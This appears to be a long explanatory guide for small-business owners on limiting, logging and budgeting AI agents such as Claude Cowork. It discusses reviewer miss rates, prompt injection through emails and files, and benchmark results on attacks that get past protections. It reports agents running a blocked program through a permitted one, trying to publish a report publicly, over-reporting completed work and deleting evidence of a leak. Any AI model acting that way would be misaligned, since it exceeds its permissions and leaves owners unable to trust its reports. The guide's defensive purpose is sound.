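Ji and colleagues warn against reading their 81.0% as a correction of Anthropic's 17%. Their test focused on ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also used a single agent model, and the actions were judged by another model, whose judgments matched a human's on 44 of the 50 actions they checked. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then. But requests from non-developers are often ambiguous, like those in the test. The owner could easily ask the agent to "archive the old Smith invoices" when she has two customers called Smith.

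The exemption for file edits also matters more to her than to a programmer. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and undo them through version history, which a folder of invoices usually lacks. If she uses Claude Code on that folder, the agent can overwrite an invoice without review, and overwriting was the most common kind of damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports. She needs a backup or a working copy, whatever the reviewer's error rate.

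### Later figures

Anthropic's later results are better. In addition to the experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted commands, Anthropic paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the user's project. The miss rate across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%. Most of these attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would do by itself, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overreach.

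Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer is never supposed to approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that 11% of the planted commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He is particularly worried about malicious outside software that a task seems to require. He isn't sure any version of auto mode could prevent that.

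Wu and colleagues' results support his concern. With auto mode on, 62.7% of their hidden-damage tasks still ended in harm. They ran a different agent model and used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the number doesn't describe the product Anthropic sells, but the cause of these failures probably applies to it too. A reviewer that sees tool calls can take account of a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because writing it was a tool call, but it can't see what a program already in the folder will do.

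### Five harmful actions

Even a low miss rate adds up. Suppose an agent attempts five harmful actions over several months, and the reviewer misses each with a probability of 17%. If the misses are independent, meaning that one result tells us nothing about the next, the probability that at least one action gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. With a miss rate of 7%, it would be about 30%.

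Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since most of those Anthropic examined had the same cause. If the reviewer reads "tidy up the customer list" as permission to delete entries, it will probably make the same mistake about every entry. In the extreme case, where all five actions get through or none do, the chance of any harm is only 17%, but if harm occurs, the owner loses all five entries. The average number of harmful actions that get through is 0.85 whether the misses are independent or all occur together.

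After a block, the agent may try something safer or the harness may end the session, so the 61% illustrates how errors accumulate but shouldn't be used as a forecast. Because the errors share a cause, a second reviewer of the same kind would probably tend to misread the same requests and add less protection than its error rate implies. A limit that doesn't interpret the request is more useful as a second line of defence.

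### Rules on tools

Standing rules are one limit that holds when nobody is watching. The harness checks each tool call against them after the model writes it, so the result of the check doesn't change if the model loses an instruction or follows a planted one.

A "never" rule holds when nobody is watching. An "ask" rule also holds, but the agent has to wait for an answer, so an owner who expected finished work may come back to find a question the agent asked ten minutes after she left. The "ask" rules that people favoured in Yan's experiment would therefore work badly for unattended tasks.

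Operators usually want to prevent an outcome, but a rule that covers one tool may not prevent it if the agent has another way to produce it. "Never send email" works well if the agent has only one way to send email. "Never delete files" is less reliable if it applies to the delete tool and the agent can also run terminal commands, which may delete files too. The operator doesn't need to know which commands do this. If the product allows it, she can turn off terminal commands for a task such as sorting invoices and drafting letters.

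### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine checks each attempt to open a file or contact an internet address. It does this as the attempt happens, regardless of how the command is worded or which program made the attempt. This avoids the main weakness of command filters, at least for files outside the sandbox.

Files inside the sandbox have much less protection, because the agent needs to change them to do its job. Wu and colleagues' clean-up command would delete the source code in a sandbox just as it would anywhere else. If the owner puts her only copy of the invoices in the sandbox, her photos and tax records outside it will be protected from the agent, but the invoices won't be.

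Sandboxes also take some effort to run. According to Anthropic, you have to configure each new capability, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation.

### Protections switched on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such protections work in practice. The researchers gave six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, 23 programming tasks in 2,500 runs. Each task was legitimate, but the researchers had added misleading material to the files, tools or websites the agent would use. They compared runs with a protection on and off, measuring how many of the attackers' aims succeeded and how many of the user's requirements the agent met.

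| Protection | Attack aims achieved, off → on | User's requirements met, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist for commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Denylist for commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on connector tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| No network access, or approved sites only | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
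| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

The researchers tested each protection on its own tasks, so the rows don't show which protection is best. The denylist did very well, and it even improved the agent's work because some of the attacks it stopped would have spoiled the result. But the researchers knew which attacks they had planted, while an operator writing a denylist has to guess.

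With the allowlist in place, attacks still achieved half their aims. In one run, the harness refused to start a forbidden program, and the agent then ran it through a permitted one. The agent had already finished its legitimate checks and didn't need the program. Limits on connectors failed in a similar way when a permitted tool could still change protected records.

Cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped much of the work, nearly always because a task needed to download something or connect to another service. The invoice task would lose much less because the agent reaches the billing mailbox through a connector.

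The same kind of setting also gave very different results across products. Limits on file locations reduced the success rate of attacks from 100% to 0% in Codex, but in Claude Code it was 97.5% with or without them. This is probably because Codex's sandbox applies to any program that tries to write a file, while the limit tested in Claude Code didn't cover the helper programs that did the damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' documented features, records that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and the folders inside it. It also lists a separate sandbox for commands, which the user has to switch on. An operator who read only about the folder limit might reasonably believe she already had the sandbox's protection.

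Zhu and colleagues also found that when a harness skipped approval altogether, attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, although the agents met more of the user's requirements. In the comparison runs a second model answered the approval requests, so the result supports automatic review but doesn't measure human attention. Protection from the same reviewing model varied widely between harnesses. Attackers achieved none of their aims in Qwen Code but 81.7% of them in Codex, probably because the harnesses submit different actions for approval. Ji and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since a reviewer can't block an action it never receives.

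All six harnesses ran on one model, GLM-5.2, which may be easier or harder to mislead than the models people normally use with them. The tasks were also for programmers. Even so, the differences between products are a good reason to doubt that a setting's name describes what it does.

### What an operator can set

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for permission systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. In some, the user describes her wishes in ordinary language, while in others she picks from fixed options or writes rules in code. Some systems predict the right permissions from her request, so she doesn't have to set any.

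Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in each proposal. Twelve proposals kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed permissions precisely and formally, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. No proposal did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious gap for anyone who grants access in a hurry.

The five commercial agents they tried offered less choice about enforcement:

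| Agent | What the operator could set | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | A setting that guaranteed a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Permission to read, change or delete files in a folder | A way to withdraw that permission within the app |
| Codex | Prompts, or automatic review for the whole session | Automatic review for some tools only |
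| ChatGPT (chat) | Yes or no to each action | Approval in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing | Any way to refuse an action |

The gap in Claude's chat product was the hardest for users to notice. With a mail tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking. Technical data in the browser showed that the system had marked the action as not needing approval, and Claude wrote that it had inferred permission from the request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. Users had no reason to think the setting allowed Claude to create a draft without asking, although doing so is fairly harmless. Cowork's current settings do include "Always ask", which requires an approval prompt in every mode.

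Michael and Roesner also found that a Cowork session kept its access to a folder permanently. New sessions started without that access, but the old permissions still applied if the user reopened an earlier session from the app's history. As far as they could tell, the user could revoke those permissions only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. If the owner gives the agent a copy of her invoice folder and deletes the copy after the task, the old permission no longer gives access to any files.

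These products change every few months, so a setting is worth testing before the owner relies on it. She could create a file called "test" in the copied folder, block deletion and ask the agent to delete the file. If the file disappears, the setting doesn't cover every way the agent can delete things. If the file is still there, that is encouraging, but the agent may have another way to delete files that it didn't try. She can test "Always ask" by requesting a calendar entry and checking whether a prompt appears before the agent adds it.

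### Access the agent never gets

The most dependable limit is to give the agent access only to what the task needs. An agent with no connection to the bank can't make a payment, even if it misunderstands the request or follows a planted instruction. Willison responded to the August results by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Yue wanted suggestions, so a connection that could read her mail but not change it would have been enough. The agent might still have tried to delete messages after losing the instruction, but the mail service would have blocked the attempt.

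Users often restore an agent's access for convenience. Cowork's built-in browser is safer for an agent to use because it is separate from the user's own browser and logins. But Anthropic also lets users import cookies from their normal browser so that they don't have to sign in again, which can give the agent access to the accounts that the separation had protected. Forgotten credentials can also give an agent access it wasn't supposed to have, as at PocketOS, where the agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it.

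Withholding access also limits what the agent can do for the owner. If it can't send email, it can prepare the monthly reminders, but she has to send them herself. With six reminders a month, the time saved by automatic sending probably isn't worth the risk of a wrong email that she can't take back.

For the monthly run, she could give the agent a fresh copy of the invoice folder and the connection to the billing mailbox, and turn off web access and terminal commands. Automatic review can stay on for anything else the agent tries. In her written request, she then only has to explain the work, including what counts as late and which bank statement to use.

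## What do logs show, and what do they miss?

After a monthly run that nobody watched, the owner finds a folder of sorted invoices and a message that the work is finished. Her limits ruled out many accidents, but the agent could still have misfiled an invoice or drafted a reminder to the wrong customer. To check, she needs a record of what it did. She may have up to four records, some more reliable than others.

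### Four records of the same task

| Record | Who writes it | Could the agent alter it? | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | The model writes all of it | What the model reported, true or not |
| The session transcript | The harness or the vendor's server, which copies down the conversation | Rarely afterwards, but much of the text comes from the model | What the operator asked, which tool calls the model made and what came back |
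| The harness's log of tool calls | The harness | Only if the agent can reach the place where the harness stores it | Which calls ran, when, and whether they reported success |
| The service's own record | The mail provider, bank or storage company | Sometimes, if its credential allows deletion | What happened in the account |

The agent's summary is the easiest record to read but the weakest evidence, because agents sometimes report work they didn't do. Their running commentary has the same weakness. In one session in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent reported adding three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser showed only two new items. Asking the agent to keep a diary doesn't solve this, because the model writes the diary too.

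The service's record is usually the best evidence of what happened outside the owner's computer. An agent can't rewrite a bank statement, but it may be able to empty a "Sent" folder. One of the compromised agents in Li and colleagues' experiment deleted the evidence of its leak. A connection that can't delete mail prevents this. The harness's log needs similar protection. If it is an ordinary file on a computer the agent can control, the agent could change or delete it, just as it could a backup.

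### A log of the invoice task

Suppose that for the December run the owner went back to a looser arrangement, with her whole Documents folder connected and a mailbox that can send. Before leaving, she listed the six late payers. The agent's closing message reads, "I moved all 80 invoices into Paid and Overdue and sent the six reminders." The harness's log, which is invented here and shortened by grouping similar lines, looks like this:

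| Line | Time | Action | Access used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | List the folder "Invoices" | Documents folder | 80 files |
| 2 | 9:01 | Read "Bank statement November" | Documents folder | Success |
| 3 | 9:03 | Read "Payroll 2026" | Documents folder | Success |
| 4 | 9:04 | Move 71 files to "Paid" | Documents folder | Success |
| 5 | 9:05 | Move 9 files to "Overdue" | Documents folder | Success |
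| 6 | 9:06 | Change "Customer list" | Documents folder | Success |
| 7 | 9:08 | Search for and read 14 emails | Mailbox token | Success |
| 8–13 | 9:10 | Send one email to each of six customers | Mailbox token | Success |
| 14 | 9:12 | Send "Customer list" to J. Marsh at Northgate | Mailbox token | Success |

She doesn't need to know any commands to read this log, only what the task required. The task required the invoices, the bank statement and the mailbox, so the agent had no need to open the payroll file on line 3. It may have done so only because the name looked relevant, but the file's contents have now gone to the company that runs the model.

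Next she compares the email recipients with her list. One of the seven emails in the log went to J. Marsh, who isn't one of the late payers. Finally, she compares the agent's closing message with the log lines that record changes. The message mentions moving invoices and sending reminders, but line 6 shows that the agent also edited the customer list.

For anything that looks wrong, she can work through five questions. Here are the answers for line 14:

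1. **What did the agent touch?** It sent the customer list, in the version it had edited six minutes earlier.
2. **Which credential did it use?** It used the mailbox token, so she should revoke that token before she investigates further.
3. **On whose instruction?** The log can't settle this. She opens the transcript and finds that one of the 14 emails asked for "an updated customer list", which points to prompt injection.
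4. **Where did the data go?** It went to an address outside the firm. She should check the "Sent" folder for the exact address and for any other messages.
5. **Can she reverse it?** She can't. She can restore her own copy of the list from a backup, but she can't take back the one she disclosed, so she may have to warn her customers.

Logs can be misleading on the third question. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, Cowork's exported events include an identifier that links every action to the prompt that triggered it. This helps when someone has given the agent several tasks. But an agent that obeys a planted instruction does so while working on the owner's request, so the identifier on line 14 would point to her prompt.

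The log also doesn't show that the agent overwrote an invoice. When she counts the files, "Paid" holds 71 but "Overdue" holds only 8, because two invoices had the same name and the second replaced the first. Line 5 still records success because the agent did carry out all nine moves. A log of tool calls shows each command and whether it ran, but often not what it changed. The developer who lost 48,218 files might have seen one line saying that a script had started. A file count or a staging system that lists changed files would show more.

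### What Claude Cowork records

Accounts of Cowork's logging seem to contradict each other, partly because they describe different records and partly because the product has changed. In February 2026, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork — Overview and Security Considerations* explained why the university had disabled Cowork. Anthropic's audit logs, compliance tools and data exports all left it out, and the conversation history existed only on each user's computer. The university couldn't have investigated an incident centrally, and reinstalling a laptop's operating system could have destroyed the only copy of that history.

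Pluto Security, a firm that examined Cowork's software, found detailed logs on those computers. A local file recorded complete tool interactions, including terminal commands, file operations and browser actions. Some of these logs stayed on the disk after the user deleted the session. Both accounts can be right, because an investigator with the laptop could read these logs even though the organisation had none it could search remotely.

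Anthropic has since filled much of that gap for its largest customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature that lets compliance staff retrieve transcripts from Anthropic's servers. What an operator can get now depends on the plan:

| Plan | What is available in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Ultra | The user's own past sessions, the files the agent delivered, and a page of past scheduled runs |
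| Team | The same, plus a stream of events that an administrator can send to the organisation's monitoring software |
| Enterprise | All of these, plus transcripts that compliance staff can retrieve |

The owner of the small firm probably has the first kind. She can open a past session and read it, but Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that she can search cloud sessions only by title. Anthropic saves the files the agent delivers but not its working files. If a customer complains in February about a wrong amount in a December reminder, the working spreadsheet that would explain the error may be gone. She can ask the agent to deliver that spreadsheet with the finished work, and she can put the month in each session's title.

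She also shouldn't count on having the local logs that Pluto found, because Pluto studied sessions that ran on the user's computer, and new tasks on her plan now run on Anthropic's servers.

The event stream on Team and Enterprise plans uses OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending records between programs. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* lists what the stream can include, such as tool calls, file access and whether a person approved each action. The stream sends nothing until an administrator sets up a destination. Even then, current versions leave out prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the organisation turns them on for each device.

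The organisation can't turn on detailed logging for scheduled tasks in the cloud. The stream would show that the agent made a connector call and that it succeeded, but not that an email went to J. Marsh. Nobody watches these runs, so an organisation that depends on them needs the Enterprise transcripts or the mail provider's records.

The transcripts also have to be switched on in advance, by an Enterprise account's primary owner. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, the feature won't recover sessions on users' computers that ended before recording began, so someone who enables it after an accident may find no record of what happened.

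According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions on users' computers for six years unless the organisation has set its own period. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, but compliance staff can't recover a transcript once someone has deleted the session. If the agent started the cloud session from a chat, deleting the chat also deletes the session. An employee can therefore destroy evidence by accident while tidying up.

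The broadest survey of other vendors, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, is a year old. It examined public documents on 30 agents up to the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed trace of actions along with the model's reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could inspect individual runs. They didn't test the agents, so a product may record more than its documents mention. Before buying an agent, an operator can run a small task in a trial account and check whether the records show which files the agent opened.

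### Missing text and exposed secrets

A transcript can leave out important events on the computer. Anthropic's server records the requests that reach its model, so its transcripts of local sessions show what the agent was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If a program on the computer deletes a folder and reports only "done", the transcript contains that word but no record of the deletion.

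By default, the transcripts also cut each long tool input or result after 10,000 bytes (very roughly 1,700 English words). A reviewer can request about a hundred times as much, but has to notice the cut first. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders. Some earlier replies are labeled to show that Anthropic couldn't match them to a response it had recorded, so their authorship is unverified.

Anthropic's transcript marks where the harness compacts or rewrites a local session's history, so a reviewer can check whether an important instruction appears in the text that follows. This marker would have been useful to Summer Yue, whose agent lost her instruction to confirm before deleting email.

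A more detailed record can do more harm if it leaks. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in these transcripts, so if the agent read a customer's bank details or a forgotten access token, the transcript may contain them in full. Pluto found that any user or program on the computer could read Cowork's local logs, and it recommends encrypting the whole disk. Encryption protects the logs if the laptop is stolen, but not from a family member who is already signed in.

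Leaving out the content avoids most of this. Cowork's event stream still always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and a path such as "Clients/Divorce/Patel" is revealing by itself. But the owner can't answer most of her five questions from a record without content. She is probably better off with a full transcript that few people can open. If she finds a password in it, she should change the password.

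### How well people find errors in these records

The owner spotted line 14 easily because the log was short and she had a list of expected recipients. People did much worse when researchers tested them with longer and less obvious records.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right total.

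In the second study, people judged finished tasks using one of three displays. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. Any log carries this risk, because an agent can take reasonable steps and still use the wrong price.

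The third study compared the display with the green ticks, an improved checklist, with the ordinary one. With the green ticks, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the ordinary display. Overall accuracy went from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. Among people who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

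The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* all knew at least basic Python and checked the agent's code, but they often missed hidden defects. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the supplied tests didn't catch. In 79% of the tasks they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, people went beyond the required tests 65 times out of 71, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect only 35 times. In five of those, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

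Programming skill helped here. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people. The tasks were all about code, so this doesn't show that a programmer would read the invoice log better than the owner. The owner knows which customers had refunds or paid in instalments, the cases most likely to expose a mistake.

Practice with feedback may also help. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. The effect of a single warning may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at most. The owner might similarly check carefully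 in the month after an accident, then hardly at all a few months later.

### Sampling, alerts and a second model

A long run can produce hundreds of lines, and the owner won't read them all every month. One option is to read a random sample. If she reads 10 of 100 lines and one line is harmful, her chance of seeing it is 10%. If five are harmful, the chance that she sees at least one is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

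or about 42%. Both figures assume that she recognises a harmful line when she sees it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a repeated mistake, such as the wrong due date on many invoices, and a poor way to find one disclosed customer list.

Alerts suit rare, serious events better because software checks every action for them. Useful ones for a small firm include a payment from the bank account, a new forwarding rule in the mailbox, a login from an unfamiliar device and, where the service offers it, the deletion of many files. The bank or mail provider can send these even if the agent's vendor offers no logging. Alerts work only for events she thought of beforehand, and if she sets too many, she'll probably start ignoring them.

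Organisations can build alerts from exported events. Niemi describes how the security team at Elastic, a software company, monitors its staff's use of Claude Code and Cowork. Calls blocked by automatic review are a good place to start because they show what the agent tried to do, and Cowork's event stream records the reviewer's verdict. But Nightfall's *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)* points out that this kind of monitoring reports actions but doesn't prevent them. An alert about J. Marsh would have arrived after the customer list had been sent, though perhaps in time to stop a second message.

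A second model can read the whole log and compare it with the request. The owner could paste in both, along with her list of late payers, and ask for every file, recipient or change that the request doesn't explain. This should work well for mechanical comparisons, such as checking seven emails against six names. It is less reliable when the request is ambiguous, since both models may misread it in the same way. Published error rates for automatic review come from checks made before an action, so they are only a rough guide to reviews done afterwards.

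A full transcript includes the results of tool calls, which Anthropic's automatic reviewer doesn't see, so the email that misled the first agent could also mislead the model reviewing the transcript. The reviewing model should have no tools, so that a successful attack could only produce a wrong report. If another company runs that model, she also has to remove passwords and customer details before pasting anything.

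For the monthly invoice task, the owner can do the most important checks herself. With the narrower billing mailbox, she sees every draft before it goes out, and she can count the files in a minute or two. Each month, she could have a second model compare the log with her request. She could also read the whole log herself after the first run and whenever she changes the task or the agent's access.

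## What does a spending cap limit?

The owner reads her log after a run is over, whereas a spending cap can end the run while she is away. But each cap covers only one kind of bill. The company that runs the model charges for model usage, other companies charge for services the agent uses through her accounts, such as rented servers, and shops charge her card for whatever the agent buys. For example, if she caps model usage at $20, the agent can still rent a $500 server.

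*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an agent ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 24 hours. Its operator wanted to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, and the agent rented five large machines for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. A cap on model usage might never have triggered, because a rented machine costs money even when the model is doing nothing. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations.

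### Why long sessions cost so much

A flat monthly subscription fixes the model bill in advance, unless the user allows automatic purchases of extra credit. Vendors bill other accounts by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that open accounts.

Agents use many tokens because the harness sends the model the whole session again on every turn, including each earlier tool call and its result. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens on the first turn, 2k on the second, and so on up to nk on the last. The total is

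k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-turn session uses 10.1 million input tokens and a 200-turn session uses 40.2 million, so doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the input.

Caching lowers the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers can reuse the work of processing text they have already seen, so they charge much less when the harness sends it again. Prices differ between models, so the table uses example prices of $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input. It leaves out the model's output and any charge for storing the cache.

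| | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10.1 million | 40.2 million |
| Cost without caching | $30.30 | $120.60 |
| Cost with caching | $3.57 | $13.14 |

Even with caching, the longer session costs nearly four times as much. Splitting the 200 turns into two sessions of 100 would roughly halve the cost.

A file costs more the earlier the agent opens it. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) works out how the text added in one step raises the cost of every later call. Suppose the agent opens a 50,000-token contract on turn 5 of 100. Reading it once costs $0.15 at the example price, and sending it again on the other 95 turns costs about $1.43, even from the cache. The owner can avoid paying for unneeded files by connecting only those the task requires, though there are more important reasons to do this.

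Cutting text out of the session to save money can end up costing more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing.

### The same task at different prices

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. On average, the most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use differed by up to a factor of 30. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest attempt and the next, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

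Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five programming tasks. When the instructions were identical, about two-thirds of runs typically cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which fits well with Bai and colleagues' findings.

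When Smékal cut a full description down to a short statement of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. But at the model's lowest reasoning setting, the cheapest description on four of the five tasks was the raw output of a failed test, so someone who can't explain a fault can still paste in the error message.

A task's cost is hard to predict. Of the problems that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best, where 1 would be perfect. If the owner asks the agent for an estimate, the task will probably cost more than the agent predicts.

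A trial run is more informative. Smékal used one cheap run to predict what the same task would cost with different descriptions and thinking settings. In 90% of cases, the actual cost was no more than 1.9 times the prediction. The method also relied on cost patterns from other programming tasks, so the owner can't copy it exactly, but she can run the invoice task once on a copy of the folder, look up the cost and set the cap at three or four times that amount. An endless loop would reach that cap, but an ordinary run rarely would.

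A forecast that a program updates during the run may eventually work better than a fixed cap. Ouyang and colleagues' forecasts were slightly worse than the best existing method before a task began, but had about 28% less error once it was under way. When the researchers replayed recorded runs and used the forecasts to decide which to stop, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than with a fixed budget, and the same share finished.

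A cap can also stop a good run halfway. If the agent reaches the cap after sending three of six reminders, restarting the task may send those three again. The owner should check the "Sent" folder before she raises the cap.

### Alerts, hard caps and prepaid balances

An alert notifies the operator but lets the agent continue, while a hard cap stops further use. A prepaid balance works like a hard cap because the service refuses requests when the credit runs out, unless the account is set to top up automatically.

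In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how automatic top-ups cost him just under $500. He is Semafor's technology editor and says he is no software developer. He had used the Codex desktop app for months without limiting how often it could buy another $5 of credit. While he was travelling in Europe with a poor connection, his agent got into a loop and kept reviewing the same data. OpenAI charged him more than 20 times on some days and did not refund him. Without automatic top-ups, the loop would have ended when the balance ran out.

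Alerts can arrive late. Suppose the owner sets an alert at $20, an agent in a loop spends $15 an hour, and the alert takes six hours to reach her. By then the bill is

$20 + 6 × $15 = $110

If the alert arrives at midnight and she reads it at eight in the morning, the bill is $230. Halving the threshold to $10 would save her only $10, because the agent spends most of the money during the eight-hour delay.

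TechRadar reports a much larger loss of this kind. A thief was using a developer's API key, the string of characters a provider uses to identify which account to charge. The developer cancelled the key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google Cloud's billing reports lagged far behind usage.

Hard caps act sooner, though not immediately. The table compares the controls described in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. AI Studio is Google's website for building things with Gemini, its family of models.

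| Control | What it stops | How quickly | What the customer still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Nothing | Never | Everything |
| OpenAI hard limit | Further requests from one project or the whole organisation | Not instantly | A small amount over the limit |
| Gemini cap in AI Studio | Further Gemini requests from one project | After about 10 minutes | Everything spent during the delay |
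| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of one service in one project | Not instantly | Requests already running, plus storage and rented machines |

The settings are easy to misread. OpenAI's monthly spend limit stops usage only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Google Cloud's cap does so only if she chooses "Spend cap enforcement" instead of "Alerts only". If she lifts a Google Cloud cap after it triggers, it won't trigger again that month unless she sets a higher amount. She can't rely on watching the bill, because actual costs sometimes take more than 24 hours to appear.

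Vendors also change these controls. Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's new monthly caps for individual projects, which rejected requests above the limit. In October 2025, Hacker News user ea016 reported that the hard limits had disappeared some months earlier (*OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*). Torii, a software vendor, dates their return to 22 July 2026. A customer who set a cap in 2024 and didn't check it again may have had only an alert for about a year.

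Providers set their own spending ceilings, but these rise with use. Google lists a ceiling of $250 for new paying Gemini customers, $2,000 for those who have paid $100 and waited three days, and at least $20,000 for those who have paid $1,000 and waited 30 days. OpenAI also moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they spend more. After a year, the ceiling that protected the owner in her first month could be far too high to help her.

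### Who pays for a stolen key

Lúcio, whose family owns a tyre shop in Brazil, described his experience in a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026). In 2021 he created a key to show Google Maps on the shop's website. Anyone could read it in the page's code, which was normal for Maps keys. In December 2025 he built a small app in AI Studio and agreed to turn on Gemini. He says this also let the old Maps key use Gemini, without warning.

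On 10 June 2026, somebody used that key to make more than 500,000 requests in an hour. The shop normally paid Google about $44 a month, but the attack cost about $14,000. The alert arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

Google charged the shop's credit card four times in 31 minutes, in amounts rising from 2,000 to 20,000 reais. The next charge failed because the card had reached its limit, but about $6,500 was still pending. A card limit can block a payment without cancelling the debt, so it doesn't cap what you owe a service that bills after use.

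The forum thread doesn't record a refund. According to The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, Google charged another customer $10,138 within minutes, despite the spending caps he said he had set. Another $5,000 in charges appeared in about five minutes while he was looking for the cause. At that rate, a cap with a ten-minute delay would let through about $10,000 over its limit. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had not refunded him when he spoke to The Register.

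Customers can't count on a refund. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a user with a $6,909 bill quotes Google's support staff as saying they generally treat any usage as "valid usage" unless a direct error by Google caused it. The easiest protection is to delete old keys and limit each remaining key to the one service it needs. Lúcio says Google planned to stop accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June, nine days after the attack on his key.

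### Limiting what an agent can buy

For purchases, the owner can set a limit with her bank or card company. The card company checks each payment itself, so the limit still works if the model misinterprets her instructions or the harness has a fault. Some companies offer virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with their own spending limits, and some of these cards work at only one merchant.

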